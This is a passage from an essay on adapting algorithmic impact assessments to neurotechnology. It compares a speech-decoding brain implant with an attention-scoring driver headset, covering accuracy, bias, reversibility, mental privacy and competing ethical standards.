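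Language is another possible source of unequal results, because the language models in speech decoders are mostly English. Card and colleagues' decoder got more than 99 per cent of words right when the man repeated English sentences from a screen. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin decoder got 61.5 per cent of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1 per cent with a language model. These figures don't show that Mandarin speakers will get worse devices, because the Mandarin decoder had only ten days of training recordings, while the English one eventually had more than a year's worth.

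Documentation becomes more important when there are too few users for statistics. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that developers who can't share brain recordings still publish datasheets and model cards, which are standard descriptions of a data set or a model. For instance, a hospital could then see that a decoder had been tested only on English speakers with ALS, and ask for a trial before offering it to a Mandarin speaker who has had a stroke.

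The language model might also be unfair to disabled speakers. Finkelstein, in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces*, notes that there are no large collections of text by people who rely on communication aids. A model trained on other people's language may therefore "correct" the way aid users normally speak. In interviews that Finkelstein cites, people with neurological diseases worried that a model would block their familiar phrases and unusual word choices.

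These worries are reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect in brain decoders. The closest evidence comes from ordinary speech recognition, where *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) finds that large language models did not increase racial bias. With Indian-accented speech, the speech recogniser Whisper inserted extra words at a rate of 9.62 per cent, while every system with a large language model stayed below 3.1 per cent. A stronger language model can therefore reduce some unequal errors. But these systems transcribed recordings of people who could speak, so a hospital would still have to test its decoder on its own patients.

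Headset makers can recruit far more people. *NeuroPath* (2026) describes an EEG system that recognises imagined movements. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 88.8 per cent across users, and it worked less well for people with long hair, probably because hair separates the electrodes from the scalp. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2024) found large differences between people but no link with age, sex or handedness. Neither study measured attention. Together they suggest that a company should check physical differences such as hair and head size as well as the usual demographic groups. Hair length can correlate with sex or religion, so a headset that works badly through long hair could disadvantage a protected group without using any data about that group.

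*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that developers may treat the most common patterns of brain activity as normal, and that their devices may then misread people with other patterns as inattentive or impaired. A driver with uncommon patterns could get a low score every day and still drive well. The company would discover this only if it compared the scores with actual driving.

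Such drivers need recourse, and correcting their scores may not be enough. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, point out that some groups may be unable to use a device at all, which is a different problem from bias in a working algorithm. They suggest that whoever introduces the device should have to offer alternatives. For the drivers, the alternative could be an ordinary reaction test.

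The practice of reviewing an assessment after a system changes also carries over to neural decoding. Card and colleagues replaced their decoder with a different type of model on the 600th day after surgery. They saw no drop in performance but did not formally test the effect of the switch. Canada requires departments to review their answers when a system's functions change, and a hospital following that rule could treat such a replacement as a reason to reassess.

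### Speaking is not an administrative decision

Notice, written reasons and appeal are safeguards for decisions that an official makes at a particular moment, such as a visa refusal. They don't apply when the woman asks for a glass of water through a neural decoder, because no official is deciding a case. Card and colleagues' decoder, for example, estimated speech sounds every 80 milliseconds. The hospital would need a different trigger for its assessment, such as the plan to implant a device that speaks for a patient.

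With the headset, the decision is easier to identify when a supervisor cancels a shift. But the supervisor might instead give the best routes to drivers with high scores and never record why. A rule that covered only formal decisions would not cover those route assignments.

The woman also both uses the software and bears its consequences, whereas in a visa office an officer uses it and an applicant bears the consequences. Wolkenstein and colleagues give the example of a paralysed person who steers a wheelchair with brain signals, and who likewise both uses the algorithm and experiences its results. They think this overlap makes an opaque algorithm less troubling than it would be in banking, as does the device's narrower set of data. If the wheelchair hits a passer-by, however, the algorithm also affects someone who isn't using it.

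When one person fills both roles, a conflict of interest disappears, but so does the opponent an applicant could complain to. The woman can't ask an official to decide without the software, because she has no equally good way to speak. Wolkenstein and colleagues therefore want the device to have a built-in veto for users, such as an emergency stop. They argue that a bank can turn down a loan without an algorithm, whereas a brain-controlled device is part of the action itself.

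Users also have to help decide what counts as a good result. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) want researchers to ask prospective users how they would balance fluency, accuracy and certainty that they meant to say the decoded words. One patient might accept more mistakes to joke with friends at normal speed, while another might want to confirm every sentence. Consultation earns at most 10 mitigation points in Canada's questionnaire and never adds a question to it, but for the implant it should determine which errors the hospital measures.

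The company uses the headset and the driver bears the consequences, so the two roles are separate again and the methods developed for visa offices fit much better.

### Errors in the person's own voice

A decoder's mistakes reach other people as the user's own words, whereas a refused applicant can usually tell that the refusal came from the immigration office. In Card and colleagues' study, a synthetic voice trained to match the man's voice before his illness could read out his sentences. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". A listener would know that something was wrong with that sentence, but not which words were wrong. A wrong date or a missing "not" would be harder to notice.

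The man rated 183,060 sentences from everyday use:

| Result | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Completely correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

About a third of the sentences therefore still contained a mistake when he moved on. This seems hard to square with 99 per cent accuracy, but that figure counts words in prompted sentences. His own sentences averaged just under 11 words. If a decoder gets each word right 99 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will get an 11-word sentence completely right with a probability of

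0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90

The difference between 90 and 53 per cent suggests that free conversation was considerably harder than the test, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. The participant also rated strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. An assessor should ask for results from everyday use and separate figures for mistakes that change the meaning.

A decoder may also produce words when its user is only listening. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested this with five people who had electrodes on their brains for epilepsy treatment. The researchers trained a decoder on brain recordings of the participants saying seven syllables, such as "do", "re" and "mi". In a separate task, the participants silently watched and listened to a woman saying the same syllables. On average, the decoder wrongly classified 37 per cent of the heard syllables as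 the participants' own speech, with a range from 4 to 93 per cent.

It also made this mistake for 23 per cent of the pauses, so part of the problem apparently came from differences between the recording sessions. After the researchers adjusted for these, the figures fell to 21 per cent for heard syllables and 7.5 per cent for pauses. The study had few participants, all of whom could speak, and decoders for whole sentences may behave differently. The problem looks fixable, since another classifier could tell speaking, listening and resting apart about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent by chance. But a hospital that tested its implant only in a quiet room would not find out whether a television could trigger it.

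Such errors matter most when others act on them. In *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 177 studies on brain devices in the care of older people and concluded that uncertain decoding can lead to misjudged care. If the screen shows that the woman agrees to an operation, a doctor could reasonably ask her to confirm it.

If the user can confirm or reject a sentence only through the decoder that produced it, that response may be decoded wrongly too. Card and colleagues' participant could correct sentences by looking at buttons on the screen, which required no brain decoding. For neural decoding, the question about recourse should therefore be whether the user has a second, independent way to say no. Some patients who can't reliably move their eyes have no such alternative.

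The headset's errors have a related effect, because a supervisor may trust the score over the driver's word. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, describes two weaknesses in such inferences. A pattern found in inattentive people could also occur in other mental states, and a pattern that holds for a group on average may not hold for a particular driver. The company can't simply believe the driver either, since drowsy people often don't notice they are drowsy. It would need outside evidence, such as whether the driver stayed in lane.

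### A decoder and a person who both change

Visa software normally stays the same until someone updates it, but Card and colleagues' decoder kept adjusting to the man's signals as he used it. About two-thirds of his new sentences could be used for further training. The software tested each adjustment on the rest and kept it only if it improved the results.

The man also changed how he used the device. At first he produced sound as he tried to speak, but later he only moved his face silently, which tired him less. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In prompted tests, silent speech was 96.5 per cent accurate, compared with more than 99 per cent when he used his voice. Even without any change to the software, the switch meant that an accuracy figure from his first months no longer described the device he was using.

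Reviews triggered by software changes would miss this. The hospital could instead set limits on the error rate and reassess when the results cross them. It should also check what the decoder learns from, because if a tired user marks a nearly correct sentence as correct, the software may learn the mistake. Drivers might also adapt to a headset, perhaps by sitting very still when this raises their scores, even if it doesn't make them more attentive.

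The question of reversibility also matters more for an implant, because undoing it takes surgery, whereas an officer can overturn a visa refusal on paper. *The Interplay of Computing, Ethics, and Policy in Brain-Computer Interface Design* (Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that even the choice of computer chip affects reversibility. A specialised chip uses less power and produces less heat, but the patient may need another operation to get a new treatment. A more flexible chip could avoid that operation but would use more energy and space.

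Removing an implant can also harm the patient. Ugur and colleagues report that some people in clinical trials had to have their implants removed because the manufacturers had gone out of business. Some had offered to accept the risk of keeping them, but nobody would have been left to maintain or replace the parts. A woman who speaks through her implant would lose her voice a second time if it were removed. The hospital should therefore ask who will maintain the device in ten years, as well as whether a surgeon can remove it.

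A driver can easily take off a headset, but the scores may stay in a personnel file for years. Answering "reversible" for the headset would be misleading unless the company could also delete the records and undo what supervisors had done with them.

### Two kinds of mental privacy

Assessors have the most difficulty predicting what someone may later infer from existing recordings. An October 2026 exchange in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report* helps distinguish this problem from the more familiar fear of mind-reading.

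Sankaran and Chiong start with how a thought becomes a spoken word. It begins as a pattern of meaning spread widely over the brain and ends as commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. A bilingual person has much the same concept of "woman" in English and Chinese, but needs different movements to say the word. Most speech implants read the movement commands, which are usually strong only when a person is trying to speak. A decoder that read patterns of meaning might also produce "speech" while its user watched a film or thought privately.

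Sankaran and Chiong therefore want assessments to consider communicative intent, meaning whether the signals show that the person wants to say something. They don't propose banning decoders that read meaning, because some strokes and diseases destroy the part of the brain that controls speech movements, and those patients may have no other option. They also don't treat movement signals as perfectly safe. In the study of inner speech, researchers decoded sentences that people silently imagined on instruction, with word error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. They couldn't decode complete, intelligible sentences when people were thinking freely.

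An assessor could test this by checking whether a decoder trained on attempted speech produces no output when the user reads, listens or thinks. That is a much better question for an implant than whether it processes personal information, because every implant does.

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, replies that communicative intent addresses only part of the problem. Mental privacy in the narrow sense concerns what a person is thinking, feeling or intending at a given moment. In the broad sense, it also covers statistical inferences about a person's traits, condition or risks, which can be made without decoding thoughts. A speech implant that perfectly respects its user's intentions could still provide data that might interest an insurer, such as how fast her disease is progressing, whether her medication works or whether her mind is declining.

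Ienca proposes different safeguards for decoding thoughts and for drawing statistical inferences from neural data. For decoding thoughts, the person should give informed consent for a particular purpose. Consent to speak through the device does little to justify statistical inferences, so organisations should have to use the data only for the purpose for which they collected it, show that the inference is necessary and proportionate, and accept independent oversight. Ienca counts consumer headsets that infer "focus" among the threats to privacy in the broad sense. For example, a driver's recordings could later be used to estimate their risk of depression, even though the headset had never revealed any of their thoughts.

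Canada's questionnaire covers the data a system uses now, but the risk here comes from future analysis of old data. Card and colleagues saved the recordings from all sessions, except when the man switched on a privacy mode, and used them to train later decoders. This was a sensible way to improve his speech, but a new use of the recordings, such as predicting dementia, should require a new assessment even if the implant stays the same.

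Lavazza (2026), in *Promises but Also Perils*, extends the concern beyond the patient's own data, because research on implants also produces methods that others could adapt, perhaps to monitor workers. Lavazza stresses that nobody can simply turn today's speech implants into surveillance tools. Patients may accept some risk to their own privacy in order to speak, but they can't consent on behalf of people who may face later devices. A hospital's assessment can't do much about this, because those devices don't exist yet. Research funders are better placed to consider it, but they would have to do so without delaying implants for people who need them now.

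### What music recommendations have in common with brain signals

Some of these difficulties also arise with other technologies. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, carried out 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform, mostly of systems that recommend music and podcasts, and interviewed eight employees. Such recommendations involve no decision by an official, and the platform's own policy determined when an assessment was required. Staff answered questions about unequal results for listeners and musicians and about realistic worst cases.

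The assessments revealed several problems. One system made collections of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Listeners in new markets could get less relevant suggestions because the platform had little data about them. Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with improving search and recommendations and reducing the use of data. However, they ran the process they were evaluating, and they note that it did not directly involve people who might have experienced the harms.

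The teams had trouble measuring fairness, often lacked a baseline for comparison, and didn't know how large a difference should prompt them to act. They also struggled with old software that nobody fully understood and with systems that depended on another team's output. None of these problems is specific to brains, and a hospital with a speech implant would face similar ones.

| Difficulty | Music recommendations | Speech implant | Attention headset |
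|---|---|---|---|
| No administrative decision | Yes | Yes | Only if supervisors use scores informally |
| User is also the person affected | Yes for listeners, no for musicians | Yes | No |
| Errors pass for the user's own words | No | Yes | No, but a score may outweigh the driver's word |
| Person and software adapt to each other | Yes, through listening habits | Yes, and brain signals drift | Possibly |
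| Hard to reverse | Rarely for listeners; musicians may lose income | Yes, removal needs surgery | The device no, the records yes |
| Data can yield later inferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The implant differs from a music recommender in that it speaks for the user and requires surgery. A listener can skip a bad recommendation, and nobody will think the listener composed the song. The other difficulties appear in both fields, though some are more serious with brain signals. For example, people have much less control over their brain signals than over what music they play.

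The headset has less in common with the implant than the word "neurotechnology" suggests. A camera that scored drivers' attention from their eyes would raise almost the same questions as the headset about accuracy, lost shifts and later use of the data. This supports Ienca and Malgieri's choice to protect mental data rather than brain data.

### Three standards for judging a device

A well-adapted questionnaire still needs an ethical standard. Even if the headset were accurate for every driver and the implant produced speech with almost no mistakes, supporters of three different standards would disagree about what an assessor should ask next.

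Wolkenstein and colleagues think that the existing ethics of algorithms covers many of the issues that brain devices raise. Like credit-scoring software, these devices can produce results that are hard to explain, uncertain or distorted by poor data, and these faults lead to familiar problems with safety, privacy, autonomy and discrimination. The best argument for this position is that tested remedies already exist. An independent auditor can check how reliably a decoder works without understanding every step inside it. Most of Canada's questions also passed the test above, at least after rewording.

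The main objection is that this body of ethics developed largely around decisions that one party makes about another. It applies well to the headset but is less useful for judging whether a sentence is really the woman's own. Wolkenstein and colleagues partly concede this by adding a veto for users. They also say that researchers have yet to work out how to audit such devices in practice.

Another position is that assessors should judge devices by their effect on central human capabilities. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the general approach, which evaluates people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. Assessors of a brain device would ask whether it keeps capabilities such as health, emotion, thought and relationships above a decent minimum, and whether it helps its user live a better life or only serves someone else's aims.

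This standard is especially useful because it gives reasons to provide technology as well as to restrain it. A woman who can't speak has lost much of her ability to take part in relationships and plan her life, so a health service has a strong reason to offer her the implant. A questionnaire that only counts risks would leave out the harm of not giving it to her. The accurate headset would be harder to justify. It could protect drivers from accidents, but if the company used it mainly to get longer shifts out of them, the company would benefit at their expense.

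Critics object that someone has to choose the list of capabilities and set a minimum for each, and that technology may keep changing both. For example, if most people could one day communicate directly from brain to brain, a person without an implant might fall below the minimum. Supporters reply that any standard would have to change in such a world. They are right, but an assessor today would still have to decide how much loss of emotional privacy is too much, and two assessors could easily disagree.

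Defenders of neurorights want the standard to be specific rights for the mind. Finkelstein lists the aims of Chile's legislation as mental privacy, personal identity, free will, equal access to neurotechnology and protection from algorithmic bias. The best argument for such rights is that they can protect a person even when the benefits to others are large. Under the ethics of algorithms, a company might defend its headset by showing that it is accurate and prevents accidents. A driver with a right to mental privacy could answer that the company should not measure attention at all, or at least must first show why a reaction test would not be enough.

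The main objection is that the proposed rights are too vague to settle actual cases. Finkelstein reports criticism that Chile's law doesn't specify how neurotechnology would affect people's rights, and notes that the law provides no means of enforcing the protection from bias. Other critics consider the law premature and existing human rights sufficient. Ienca, who has written in favour of protecting mental privacy, doubts that a single framework of neurorights is enough, because decoding a thought and estimating a risk call for different legal rules. A court that upheld the driver's right to mental privacy would still have to decide whether an attention score is a decoded thought or a risk estimate.
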